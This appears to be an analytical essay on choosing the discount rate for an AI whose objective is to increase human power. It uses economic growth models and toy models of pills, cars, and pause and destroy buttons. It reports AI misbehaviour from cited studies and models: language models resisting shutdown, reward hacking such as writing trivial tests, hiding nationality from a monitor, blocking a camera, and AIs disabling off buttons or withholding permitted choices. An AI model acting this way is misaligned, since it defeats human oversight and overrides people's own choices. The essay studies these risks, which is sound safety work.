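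Concentration is better here partly because there is so little to share. With 4 units and the same squared returns, an equal split is far better, giving 0.125 against 1.00002 for full concentration (lower is better). The preference changes at about 1.9 units. Below that, sharing leaves both people with very little power, while above it each half is enough to make a real difference.

Heitzig and Potham also study a more realistic model, in which the world has many yes-or-no features and a person can use one unit to decide one of them instead of leaving it to a coin toss. Returns in that model neither rise steadily nor fall steadily, but an equal split is still optimal whenever M is even. Increasing returns are therefore an exception to equal sharing, though probably a narrow one.

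The same arithmetic applies to one person in two periods, where the effect of the pure rate depends on f. With one unit to divide, f(m) = m and γ_r = 0.99, the AI puts 50.7% of the resource into the first period. With f(m) = m², it puts all of it there. At γ_r = 1, the squared case is a tie between giving everything to the first period and giving everything to the second, so even slight discounting moves the whole resource to the first. A designer who considers 0.99 a mild setting should check for projects with increasing returns, such as a bridge that is useless until it is finished.

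### Whether human power will grow

With a pure rate of zero, the effective rate is positive only if P rises, and it is uncertain whether AI will raise it. The hopeful forecast is that AI will continue the trend of earlier technologies, which let ordinary people travel further, learn more and survive more illnesses. AI systems already help people without training to write software or understand a contract. If expert help becomes cheap for everyone, the number of goals a typical person can achieve could grow very quickly.

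The opposing forecast is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a process in which AI replaces people at work and in economic decisions, AI-made content changes the culture, and the state comes to rely on AI systems that need no democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process is effectively irreversible. No AI has to seize control for this to happen. Under this forecast, g in the power objective would be negative for a long time.

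Jedlička replies that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so trends can branch or reverse. This is a good reason not to extend a decline in a straight line for a century. It also applies to the hopeful forecast, because conflict over AI could interrupt growth. Jedlička does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and people who have lost their economic role may have little left to bargain with.

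*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts the argument's claim that cultures used to have to keep people economically productive, and so alive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. However, it holds that the most convincing versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI or on some people gaining power over the rest. Even if that is right, it does not make g positive, because P gives so much weight to people with little power that concentrating power can lower P while average power rises.

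Suppose nine people have 10 bits each and a tenth person has 1 bit. Over ten years, the nine each gain 0.1 bits a year and the tenth loses 0.1 bits a year. Average power rises from 9.1 bits to 9.9, but with ξ = 1, P falls from 0.97 to −0.01, and the effective rate at η = 1.1 is about −7.5%. If the tenth person instead stayed at 1 bit, P would rise by only about 0.0125 bits and there would be almost no discounting. The prospects of the weakest people largely determine whether this reason for discounting applies.

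Population growth also lowers P. If the population grows by 1% a year and each person's power stays the same, P falls by 0.014 bits a year, which gives an effective rate of −1.1%. Few people would regard this as a decline. A designer could avoid this effect by averaging over people instead of summing, but would then have to drop the axiom that an additional all-powerful person leaves P unchanged.

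There is little direct evidence about the trend. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases became more common in feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave feedback could explain this.

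These findings provide little evidence about g. The study measured whether people act on accurate beliefs and their own values within a situation, which it explicitly distinguishes from their capacities. Someone who lets a chatbot write all their messages can keep the ability to write them. Losing a skill also need not reduce power. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, have satellite positioning. To estimate g, researchers would need to track what people can still achieve over time, including when the AI is unavailable.

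### Negative discount rates

Economists have already worked out how to discount when growth might fail. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, reject the common practice of discounting climate policy at the market rate of return. They instead derive the rate from a social objective and argue that it may well be negative.

Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate that at a discount rate of 1.4%, a dollar invested today must return at least $4.02 after a century to be worthwhile, and at 2.7% it must return $14.36. At −1%, 37 cents would be enough, because the people who receive it would need it so much more.

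One of their reasons is that future growth is uncertain. For power, suppose P will either rise or fall by 0.1 bits a year, and the AI does not know which. With η = 1.1, δ = 0 and ρ = 1, it averages the weights of an extra bit over the two cases:

| Chance that power falls | Average weight after 50 years | Equivalent yearly rate | Average weight after 100 years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
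| 1% | 0.47 | +1.5% | 20 | −3.0% |
| 10% | 4.5 | −3.0% | 205 | −5.3% |
| 50% | 23 | −6.2% | 1,024 | −6.9% |

If power is equally likely to rise or fall, its expected growth is zero. The Ramsey rule for a known g would then give a discount rate of zero, but the average weight on future power still rises steeply over time. Even a 1% chance of decline makes the discount rate negative over a century. Weitzman's result about uncertain returns also applies here, except that the lowest possible rate is below zero.

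A person's power cannot fall below 0 bits, so only people who start with at least 10 bits can lose 0.1 bits a year for a century. If people start with 3 bits, the weight of an extra bit can never rise above 9.8 times its present value. If they start with 100, the ceiling is about 10³³, which is so high that a remote chance of total disempowerment could dominate every plan. A designer who finds this unacceptable could choose a smaller η, but that would also do less to limit investment for people who will be better off.

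Fleurbaey and Zuber's other main reason is that climate policies help most when the climate turns out badly, so their benefits reach people who are poor. Projects that affect power differ in the same way. Teaching people to use more advanced AI systems helps most if those systems remain under human direction, while keeping engineers who can run an electricity grid by hand helps most if the systems do not. Suppose each project would deliver one extra bit in fifty years, but only in the future that suits it, and the two futures are equally likely. The second project would be worth 2,048 times as much as the first. A single discount rate would value them equally, because both benefits arrive on the same date.

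In a working-paper version of the article, Fleurbaey and Zuber conclude that the choice of long-run discount rate should focus on the worst case for the most disadvantaged populations. The power objective has the same focus, because P gives priority to the least powerful people and the average over futures gives priority to the bleakest futures.

The parallel with climate policy is imperfect because an AI powerful enough to change g has to forecast the results of its own plans, and an error in that forecast changes how much weight it gives to later people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models that lead to wishful thinking. If an AI expects power to rise by 0.1 bits a year and it falls by that much instead, the AI gives a bit fifty years away 1/2,048 of the weight it should have. It would then favor the present most when later people most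 need its help. Testing plans against a forecast of falling power would guard against this better than lowering the pure rate, which is already zero in this example.

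## The case for a short-sighted AI on safety grounds

A designer could reject every argument that later power is worth less and still choose a low γ_r because of how it changes the AI's behaviour. An AI that gives the distant future a lot of weight has more reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources for later, and to keep people away from risks they want to take. On this view, a high discount rate is a safeguard rather than a judgement that people in 2150 matter less than people today, so a designer who found a better safeguard should give it up.

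### Patience and the off switch

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. According to one of the paper's theorems, patience makes this harder.

Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if it does not care in which order its successes come, and minimally patient if, in at least one case, it accepts a smaller success now for a larger one later. Suppose a minimally patient agent would rather carry on than shut down at some later step, and would make a sacrifice now for a larger success after that step. It then prefers sacrificing and carrying on to simply carrying on, and prefers simply carrying on to shutting down. If its preferences are transitive, it also prefers sacrificing and carrying on to shutting down, so it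 will make the sacrifice to keep the shutdown button unpressed. By similar reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down will make a sacrifice to have the button pressed.

The amount an agent will sacrifice to avoid being shut down rises steeply with its patience. Suppose the agent discovers one fact per step and expects someone to switch it off for good in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the facts it would lose are worth 3.5 present facts. At 0.99 they are worth 90, and at 0.999 about 990.

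An agent needs some patience, because without any it would consider only the next step. Since every action starts a new step, Thornley expects its behaviour to look like wild flailing.

The theorem applies less directly to an AI that aims at human power. Thornley's agent achieves nothing after shutdown, but people keep much of their power when an AI is shut down, and that power still counts in the AI's objective. The AI's reason to resist shutdown is therefore only as strong as the difference its help makes to human power, though that difference could be large for a very useful AI.

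Tests on existing systems provide little evidence about patience. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models still managed to answer further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the behaviour, and finishing the next maths problem requires hardly any concern for the future.

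### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Older work concerns the AI's own power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The measure depends on the agent's discount factor. In many environments, the agent does best under most reward functions by keeping its options open, which usually includes staying switched on.

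Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the same action can seek power at one discount factor and not at another. Suppose an agent can enter a nearby room with three possible outcomes or walk one step further to a room with nine. It will keep the outcome it picks forever, and each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the far room if the best of the nine rewards, multiplied by the discount factor γ, exceeds the best of the three. The probability of this is 0.75γ³, which is 9% at a factor of 0.5, 55% at 0.9 and 73% at 0.99.

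A short-sighted agent in this example usually passes up the larger set of options, but it still has a reason to prefer three options to one. The thesis suggests that short-sighted agents may gather short-term power while far-sighted ones gather long-term power. Lowering the discount factor may therefore only change which kind of power an AI pursues. A low discount factor is a weak safeguard if the AI can do something dangerous quickly, such as copying itself to another computer.

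The discount factor also differs from how far ahead an agent can predict. An AI may give great weight to outcomes a century away but be able to plan only a week ahead. It is then sensible for the AI to gather general-purpose resources, because it cannot yet tell what it will need.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended Turner's approach in 2023 to agents that face a situation unlike their training. As Thorstad explains, they take a reward function that favours shutting down and swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the discount factor is high enough, the swapped function favours staying on. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, so the more such states there are, the more likely the agent is to avoid shutdown.

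Thorstad finds that assumption implausible. A person who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one, and modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad raises a related objection to Turner's argument, which is that we can infer little about what a particular agent will do from what most rearrangements of its values would favour.

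That objection seems right for an AI with a known objective. A designer who uses Heitzig and Potham's formula can calculate what it favours without averaging over reward functions that nobody intends to use. The general theorems remain a warning about what could happen if training produced an unintended objective.

### Training without foresight

The best experimental evidence for short-sightedness comes from the training experiments in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). *MONA* studies reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the blind spot. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its actions, encourages such plans because it gives early steps credit for later rewards.

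Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each step only on that step's own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. To keep the AI useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later. The overseer must judge this without seeing how the step turns out.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which the tests helped to score. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests so easy that trivial code could pass them. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA version had a lower measured score and wrote much better programs.
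- A language model rewrote loan applications, with a monitor checking for any mention of nationality, and then decided whether to accept them. Under ordinary training it learned to hide the nationality in its text and use it in the decision. With MONA it did not.
- In a grid world, an agent pushed blocks to a target while a camera watched. Under ordinary training it blocked the camera so that it could score twice. With MONA it scored once, as intended.

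These results support a discount factor of 0 much more than they support 0.9. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 for writing good tests and then 0.4 for the program, or 0.5 for writing easy tests and then 1 for the program. It prefers the easy tests whenever its discount factor is above 1/6. When a hack increases reward after only one or two steps, a moderately short horizon does little to prevent it.

The method does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user, and the AI still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on actual outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. Both language-model settings had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about plans that last for years. The AI may also perform worse, because it cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and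 colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players until after the game. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

For an AI that works to raise human power, MONA would leave the choice of discount rate to the overseer, who must still decide how much a step's effect on people in 2100 should count. The overseer could use a rate of zero while the training stays short-sighted. This would provide some of the safety of a low discount factor without giving later people less weight. It would not protect against slow harms that the overseer does not foresee.

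### A harmful pill

Heitzig and Potham's toy models show how patience changes an AI's choices when it plans with the power objective itself. The calculations are simplest when power is expressed as an effective number of goals. For one person, with ξ = η = 1, powerlessness at each step is 1 divided by that number, so someone with 100 effective goals (6.6 bits of power) has a powerlessness of 0.01.

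In the coma-pill model described earlier, Heitzig and Potham let x be the effective number of goals the person can attain while awake. Having the pill raises this number to x + v, where v is the person's chance of getting into a coma if they want to, raised to the power ζ. With an 80% chance and ζ = 2, v is 0.64. In a coma, the person's powerlessness is 1.

Providing the pill lowers powerlessness by 1/x − 1/(x + v) per step, which is about v/x² when x is large. If the person takes it, powerlessness rises by almost 1 in every later step, and these increases have a discounted total of about γ_r/(1 − γ_r). If p is the chance that the person takes the pill in any one step, the AI provides it only if

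p < ((1 − γ_r)/γ_r) × v/x², approximately.

With x = 100, the limit is v/90,000 at γ_r = 0.9 and about v/1,000,000 at 0.99, so the more patient AI's limit is about eleven times as strict. If the pill caused only one step of sleep, the limits would be v/9,000 and v/9,900, so almost all of this difference arises because the coma is permanent.

Few people would object to an AI that withholds such a pill, but the same reasoning applies to useful things that carry some danger. Suppose a car would double a person's effective goals from 100 to 200, each time step is a year, and a person who dies stays in the sum with zero bits. The AI provides the car only if the yearly chance of a fatal crash is below about 1 in 1,800 at γ_r = 0.9, or 1 in 19,600 at γ_r = 0.99. If the actual chance is 1 in 15,000, the short-sighted AI provides the car and the patient one withholds it. This is the strongest part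 of the case for short-sightedness, because many people would accept that risk and resent an AI that refused it for them.

However, the model exaggerates the effect because it assumes that the person would otherwise live forever. If they also have a 2% chance per year of dying from other causes, the limits become about 1 in 1,500 at γ_r = 0.9 and 1 in 6,600 at 0.99. Even with no discounting, the limit is 1 in 9,900, so the AI provides the car in every case. A realistic lifespan removes much of the overprotectiveness that a high discount rate was meant to prevent. A low discount rate still makes a large difference when a loss would continue through later generations.

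### Pause and destroy buttons

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses the AI and the other destroys it. The person has y effective goals with the AI's help and x without it, and d = y − x is the difference the AI makes. Each enabled button adds one goal. (The paper's appendix labels x and y as bits, but its algebra works only if they are effective numbers of goals.)

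The AI expects the person to choose a pause with probability p at each step, and to press the destroy button with probability q if it is enabled. When x and y are large compared with d, an extra goal lowers powerlessness by about 1/y² per step, while losing the AI's help raises it by about d/y². The AI therefore prefers an enabled pause button to no buttons if

p < 1/(γ_r d),

and it leaves the destroy button enabled as well if

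q < (1 − γ_r)/(γ_r(1 + d(1 − γ_r p))).

The added 1 is there because destroying the AI also takes away the pause button. The factor 1 − γ_r p allows for the time the AI would have been paused anyway. With d = 10 and p = 5%, the limits are:

| γ_r | Highest chance of a pause, per step | Highest chance of destruction, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 1.05% |
| 0.99 | 10.1% | 0.096% |
| 0.999 | 10.0% | 0.0095% |

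A pause in this model usually lasts one step, because the person restarts the AI at the next step with probability 95%. The benefit of the button and the loss from using it both continue at a steady rate, so discounting affects them almost equally. If the AI is destroyed, however, the person loses its help in every later step. An AI with a discount factor of 0.999 gives those steps about a hundred times as much total weight as one with a factor of 0.9, so its limit is about a hundred times lower.

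The approximation slightly overstates the destruction limits. For y = 100 and x = 90, the full formula gives limits about a tenth lower, such as 0.086% at γ_r = 0.99.

A high discount rate makes the AI more willing to accept destruction, but it also makes the AI give almost no weight to human power in the distant future. For the AI to leave the button enabled when the chance of use is 1% per step, γ_r has to be about 0.905. If steps are years, human power a century away then has a weight of less than 0.0001.

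Discounting helps even less with pausing, which people would probably want to do more often. If the AI's help is worth 50 effective goals out of 1,000 and the chance of a pause is 5%, the AI disables the pause button unless γ_r is below about 0.4. The AI's usefulness causes this problem, and it matters for the destroy button too. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, with y = 100, γ_r = 0.99, p = 1% and q = 0.1%, the AI leaves both buttons enabled only if the person would keep at least about 92 effective goals without the AI.

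The problem arises because destruction is permanent, so a designer could make it less permanent. Suppose people can restore the AI from a backup ten steps after destroying it. With d = 10 and p = 5%, the highest acceptable chance of destruction is then 1.6% at γ_r = 0.9, 1.0% at 0.99 and 0.96% at 0.999. With a backup, a very patient AI accepts almost as high a chance of destruction as an AI with a factor of 0.9 does without one, and the designer doesn't have to give later people less weight. A backup does not help if people want to destroy the AI permanently because it is dangerous.

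Another option is to make the AI neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. After training, they chose at random between shorter and longer runs and collected close to the maximum number of coins for each length. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up a longer run half the time however many coins it would bring, so its potential losses have no upper limit.

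For the power objective, this approach would separate two kinds of patience that a single γ_r combines. The AI could be neutral about its own running time and still prefer, among plans with the same running time, the one that leaves people in 2150 with more power. It would also make no effort to stay available when people needed it, which might be an acceptable drawback in a system that others can restart. Grid-world results cannot show whether the training would work on an AI capable of long-term planning.

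The button model also leaves out why people want to stop the AI. Thorstad compares an AI to a dog that would like to eat something it has found but prefers to drop it when its owner tells it to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an AI that cares about the outcome should take that evidence into account.

Patience can make an AI more willing to stop. Suppose a person has 100 effective goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and a request to stop makes the AI suspect that carrying on will permanently reduce the person to a single goal in ten steps' time. With a discount factor of γ_r = 0.99, the AI prefers to stop if it considers this harm at least 0.12% likely. With γ_r = 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.32%, because a short-sighted AI gives more weight to the help it can provide in the meantime. Whether patience makes an AI easier or harder to stop therefore depends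 on whether the AI believes the warning.

### Losses beyond the horizon

The main reply to the safety argument is that a short-sighted AI neglects slow harm. Suppose the coma begins 50 steps after the person takes the pill. With x = 100, the limit rises only from about v/1,000,000 to v/600,000 at γ_r = 0.99, but from v/90,000 to about v/460 at γ_r = 0.9. The short-sighted AI now accepts a risk about 1,300 times as high as the patient one does, although the coma is just as permanent. Many real dangers build up slowly, including pollution and the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

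Heitzig and Potham suggest that having the AI choose actions at random, with odds that favour a higher L, avoids this problem. According to their paper, a delay shifts every action's score by the same constant, so the probabilities stay the same and the AI has a reason to avoid disempowering people even in the far future.

This is true only if the steps before the loss add nothing to the sum. For one person with 1 bit of power, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the sum is 50 if they keep the bit forever and 100 if they lose it immediately and permanently, so the immediate loss lowers L by 1 bit. If they lose it permanently after 100 steps instead, those steps still add 31.7, and the later steps add 36.6, double the 18.3 they would add without the loss. The total is then 68.3, so the loss lowers L by only 0.45 bits.

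The last two columns below give the chance that the AI picks the harmful action when its only alternative is an otherwise identical harmless one. They use β_r = 5, as in the earlier comparison of extinction and survival.

| Start of the permanent loss | Fall in L at γ_r = 0.99 | Chance of harmful choice at 0.99 | Chance of harmful choice at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 bit | 3% | 3% |
| After 100 steps | 0.45 bits | 17% | 4% |
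| After 500 steps | 0.009 bits | 49% | 9% |

At γ_r = 0.99, the AI is nearly indifferent between causing and avoiding a loss 500 steps away, even when avoiding it requires no sacrifice. Any small immediate benefit from the harmful action would lead the AI to choose it. The logarithm does not prevent the far future from being discounted.

Some protection remains even with γ_r = 0, because a person's present power includes goals that take time to attain. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that must decide how many times a person has to give a command before it obeys. The person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and γ_h is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this chance to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly. The AI therefore asks for one confirmation, even though it gives no weight to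 power at later steps.

This protection covers only people who are alive now. It also weakens the safety argument, because if people rely on the AI for goals that take years, the prospect of its destruction lowers their present power too. The button model leaves this out by holding x and y fixed. To make an AI indifferent to being destroyed, a designer might have to lower γ_h as well as γ_r, and the AI would then neglect people's own long-term plans.

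### Temporary disempowerment

A patient AI might also take power from people now because it expects to give them more later. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed an ideal called "fractal empowerment", in which more capable agents help less capable ones, including their own predecessors, to gain power. Ngo prefers empowerment to welfare as an aim partly because it is harder to fake. Conquest takes away people's power immediately but can leave their welfare much the same, as Ngo thinks the British conquest of India largely did at first. An agent that promises to empower people after conquering them may never do so.

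In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic replied that empowering people now can conflict with empowering them in the long run. For example, software for designing biological agents gives its users new abilities but could let one of them start a pandemic. A second critic pointed out that countries conscript citizens to resist invaders and parents make children do homework, both to protect people's later power. This critic also doubted that empowerment is any harder to fake than welfare, since a revolutionary dictatorship can also promise to hand over power later and never do it.

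Ngo conceded that present and long-run power sometimes conflict but thought temporary disempowerment is rarely necessary. On this view, conscription is more common in wars fought for bad reasons, and very strict parenting often backfires. An ideal of empowerment would at least push agents towards the less coercive option when there is one.

These examples support caution about promises of later power, because people cannot check them until it may be too late to object. A low γ_r makes an AI less likely to act on such promises, but it also weakens the AI's reason to restrict the pandemic software. A more precise limit would forbid the AI from taking away people's existing power for the sake of later gains, whatever its discount factor. The AI could still decline to hand out dangerous software, but it could not confiscate software already in use, so the designer would need an exception for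 threats to other people's lives.

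## How the rate divides effort between helping now and building for later

In an online debate about whether AI systems should maximise people's long-run empowerment, two critics objected that such an AI would want people to gather resources and never spend them. Someone who keeps £5,000 in the bank can do more next year than someone who spends it on a holiday, and the same holds the year after. The proposal's author conceded that emphasising the long run favours saving, but replied that a lot of spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends strengthens friendships that people can draw on later. An expensive meal eaten alone at home brings no such benefit, so an AI that valued only later options would always advise against it.

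Economists make a similar complaint about a pure rate of zero. Arrow calculated that it would require each generation to save at least two thirds of its income. In his work on economic growth, Koopmans found that if later generations get too much weight, there may be no best plan, because postponing consumption a little longer always improves the total.

### Savings that nobody may spend

The difference between the two complaints matters for the choice of γ_r. In the economists' models, saving is valuable only because somebody eventually consumes. The power objective counts what people are able to do, so savings add to the total every year they remain unspent, and spending them adds nothing. A higher discount rate reduces the weight of the options lost by spending, but it never gives the AI a reason to favor spending savings on a holiday.

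Heitzig and Potham's measure of power gives the holiday some protection. They calculate a person's chance of attaining each goal from how the AI will actually behave, so if the AI would block the holiday, the person cannot attain it and has less power now. For the same reason, an AI that asks people to confirm their commands still obeys eventually, although Heitzig and Potham conclude in their 2025 paper that a more patient AI will ask more often.

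A small calculation shows how far this protection goes. Suppose a person has 100 effective goals, and permission to buy a certain luxury would add one more. If they buy it, they have only 95 effective goals in every later year. With ξ = η = 1, permission lowers powerlessness by 1/100 − 1/101 a year until the purchase. The purchase then raises it by 1/95 − 1/100 a year, which is 5.3 times as much. The AI therefore allows the luxury only if the yearly chance that the person buys it is below

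(1 − γ_r)/(5.3γ_r)

This limit is 2.1% at γ_r = 0.9, 0.19% at 0.99 and 0.02% at 0.999. If the person's income restores their savings within a year, the limit rises to 1/(5.3γ_r), which is about 20% at all three factors. The objection is therefore serious for spending that permanently reduces someone's wealth, but much weaker for spending out of income. A rule that the AI may not interfere with people's own purchases would address both cases and leave γ_r free for other purposes.

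Such a rule leaves open how the AI should use its own effort. The AI can spend a year helping people directly or building something that will give them more power later, such as a school or a power station. The three models below show how the discount rate affects this choice. They are simple illustrations rather than published results, and they assume the AI knows exactly what the results of its actions will be.

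Each model compares two ways of valuing power. The first adds up discounted bits directly, so the hundredth bit counts as much as the first. The second uses the formula for L, with η = 1.1 as in the 2025 experiments. Heitzig and Potham's axioms about time allow both.

### One bit now or a tenth of a bit for ever

In the first model, the AI can give people one extra bit of power in the present period only, or it can build something that gives them an extra 0.1 bits in every period from the tenth onwards. Counting bits linearly, the direct help is worth 1. The building is worth

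0.1 × (γ_r¹⁰ + γ_r¹¹ + …) = 0.1γ_r¹⁰/(1 − γ_r)

This comes to 0.35 at γ_r = 0.9, 1.2 at 0.95 and 9.0 at 0.99. The AI builds once γ_r exceeds about 0.944, a rate of 5.8% per period. Most of the discount factors people discuss for an AI with yearly steps are well above 0.944, so the AI would build.

The discount factor above which the AI builds for later is not very sensitive to the delay before benefits start. The threshold is 0.909 if they start in the next period, 0.958 if they start after 20 periods, and 0.974 if they start after 50. A patient AI will therefore accept long delays for a modest permanent gain.

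If the same choice comes up in every period, an AI with a discount factor above 0.944 always builds instead of helping directly. People get nothing extra for the first ten periods. After that, their extra power grows by 0.1 bits per period as each new project takes effect. In period 19 it reaches the one bit that direct help would have provided, and by period 36 the undiscounted total has also caught up with that from direct help. By period 100 people have 9.1 extra bits. Everything this AI builds eventually increases what people can do, so it is not hoarding. But people who live only through the first 18 periods would have been better off with an impatient AI.

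If people's power is otherwise constant, replacing the linear count with η = 1.1 favours building for later over direct help. The first part of an extra bit then counts for more than the last part, so an extra 0.1 bits is worth 0.138 times as much as a whole extra bit, rather than 0.1 times. This lowers the threshold from 0.944 to 0.932.

Suppose instead that aggregate power P rises by 0.1 bits per period whatever the AI does. Each later bit then counts for less, so building for later is worth only 0.87 times as much as direct help even with γ_r = 1, and the AI helps now at every discount factor up to 1. In this model, η makes building less favorable only when later people will be more powerful anyway.

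### What share to invest

In most real choices, an AI can split its effort between helping now and building for later. The second model is the constant-return growth model behind Arrow's savings figures. People own a stock of resources K that earns a return R, the return on building. The AI devotes an amount c of the income to present use and invests the rest. As before, the number of goals people can attain is proportional to c, and the population is fixed and equal.

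The value of a moment is then proportional to −c^(−η), and the value of one more unit of c is proportional to c^(−(1+η)). On the best path, the AI cannot gain by moving a unit from one date to another. A unit invested grows at the rate R, while its weight falls at the rate δ, so the value of an extra unit in use must fall at the rate R − δ. If c grows at a rate g, that value falls at (1 + η)g. Setting the two equal gives

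g = (R − δ)/(1 + η)

The stock K grows at the same rate as c, so the AI invests gK each year out of an income of RK. The share invested is therefore

g/R = (1 − δ/R)/(1 + η)

Counting bits linearly corresponds to setting η to 0. If δ exceeds R, the formula gives a negative share, and the AI would run the stock down.

| Pure rate δ | R = 5%, η = 1.1 | R = 5%, linear bits | R = 50%, η = 1.1 | R = 50%, linear bits |
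|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | approaches 100% | 48% | approaches 100% |
| 1.5% | 33% | 70% | 46% | 97% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 43% | 90% |

With a return of 5%, typical of an economy, both δ and η have large effects. A pure rate of 1.5% cuts the invested share by nearly a third, and a rate of 5% ends investment. With no pure discounting and η = 1.1, the share is 48%. That is still a heavy demand, because people start with about half of what they could use if they invested nothing and need 27 years of growth to reach that level.

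A return of 50% is relevant to an AI that can design and run factories, laboratories and further AI systems, though it may seem high. The pure rate enters the formula only through the ratio δ/R, so at this return a pure rate of 1.5% hardly restrains investment. With linear bits, people use 3% of their income, compared with 54% when η is 1.1. Their use of resources then grows faster, and it overtakes the η = 1.1 path after about 11 years. At a return of 5% and the same pure rate, the early sacrifice is smaller, but overtaking takes about 44 years.

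The formula can also give impossible results. Using 3% of an income instead of all of it lowers a person's power by 5.1 bits, which is more than the total for someone who could have had 3 bits. The model allows power to fall below zero, although a real person would have no choices left at zero. The minimum level of power for each generation, suggested in reply to Arrow, would rule this out.

In the version of the growth model that Koopmans helped to develop, the return is not constant but falls as capital accumulates. Investment continues until the return on one more unit, after wear and tear, has fallen to δ. Growth then stops (if technology and population are constant), so η no longer matters. It affects how quickly people get there, while the pure rate alone determines where they end up. If capital earns a third of income and 5% of it wears out each year, the final share of income that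 goes into investment is

(1/3) × 5%/(5% + δ)

The share that goes to building for later is 33% at δ = 0, 26% at 1.5% and 17% at 5%, and all of it replaces worn-out capital. A zero rate seems to require much less sacrifice in the present here than it does with a constant return, and choosing between 0% and 1.5% makes a moderate difference.

How resources turn into power matters even more than how returns behave. If the number of bits, rather than the number of goals, is proportional to the resources in use, the value of a moment is proportional to −2^(−ηc), with c in bits. The same reasoning about moving a unit between dates then gives growth of a fixed number of bits per year, (R − δ)/(η ln 2). The AI invests a fixed amount each year, worth

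(1 − δ/R)/(η ln 2) bits

With δ = 0 and η = 1.1, people invest 1.3 bits' worth of resources. That is 1.3% of an income that would buy 100 bits, and 13% of an income that would buy 10 bits. Excessive saving practically disappears for the rich, even though the AI does not discount for time.

With a linear count, the same assumption has the opposite result. Each unit of resources adds the same value whenever people use it, and invested resources grow. As long as R is above δ, any date for starting to use the resources is worse than a later one, so the AI does best by investing everything. People would then never use anything, as the critics feared. A pure rate slightly above R makes the AI use everything immediately. No rate gives a sensible compromise between the two, so a designer who wants one needs some form of diminishing value.

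### When to hand over

An AI might also keep control of a project until it is ready and then hand it over. In the third model, people have zero bits of power until the handover. If the AI waits T years, they then receive 1 + 0.1T bits and keep that amount for ever.

Waiting one more year deprives people of 1 + 0.1T bits for that year and adds 0.1 bits to every year afterwards. Counting bits linearly, the later gain is worth 0.1/δ. The AI hands over when the loss has grown to equal the gain:

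1 + 0.1T = 0.1/δ, so T = 1/δ − 10

With η, handing over reduces powerlessness from 1 to x = 2^(−η(1 + 0.1T)), so another year of waiting costs 1 − x. The same year lowers x for all later years, at a speed of kx, where k = 0.1 × η × ln 2. For η = 1.1, k is about 0.076. The later gain is worth kx/δ, and setting it equal to 1 − x gives x = δ/(δ + k). Solving for the date,

T = (10/η) × log₂(1 + k/δ) − 10

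| Pure rate δ | Wait, linear bits | Power received | Wait, η = 1.1 | Power received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 years | 100 bits | 47 years | 5.7 bits |
| 1% | 90 years | 10 bits | 18 years | 2.8 bits |
| 5% | 10 years | 2 bits | 2 years | 1.2 bits |

In the linear case, dividing the pure rate by ten makes the wait roughly ten times as long. With η = 1.1, the same change adds only about 30 years once the rate is low, because the AI has little to gain by raising people from 6 bits to 7. For a designer choosing between a δ of 0.1% and 0.01%, the choice therefore changes the wait by about 30 years with η = 1.1, compared with about 9,000 years in the linear case.

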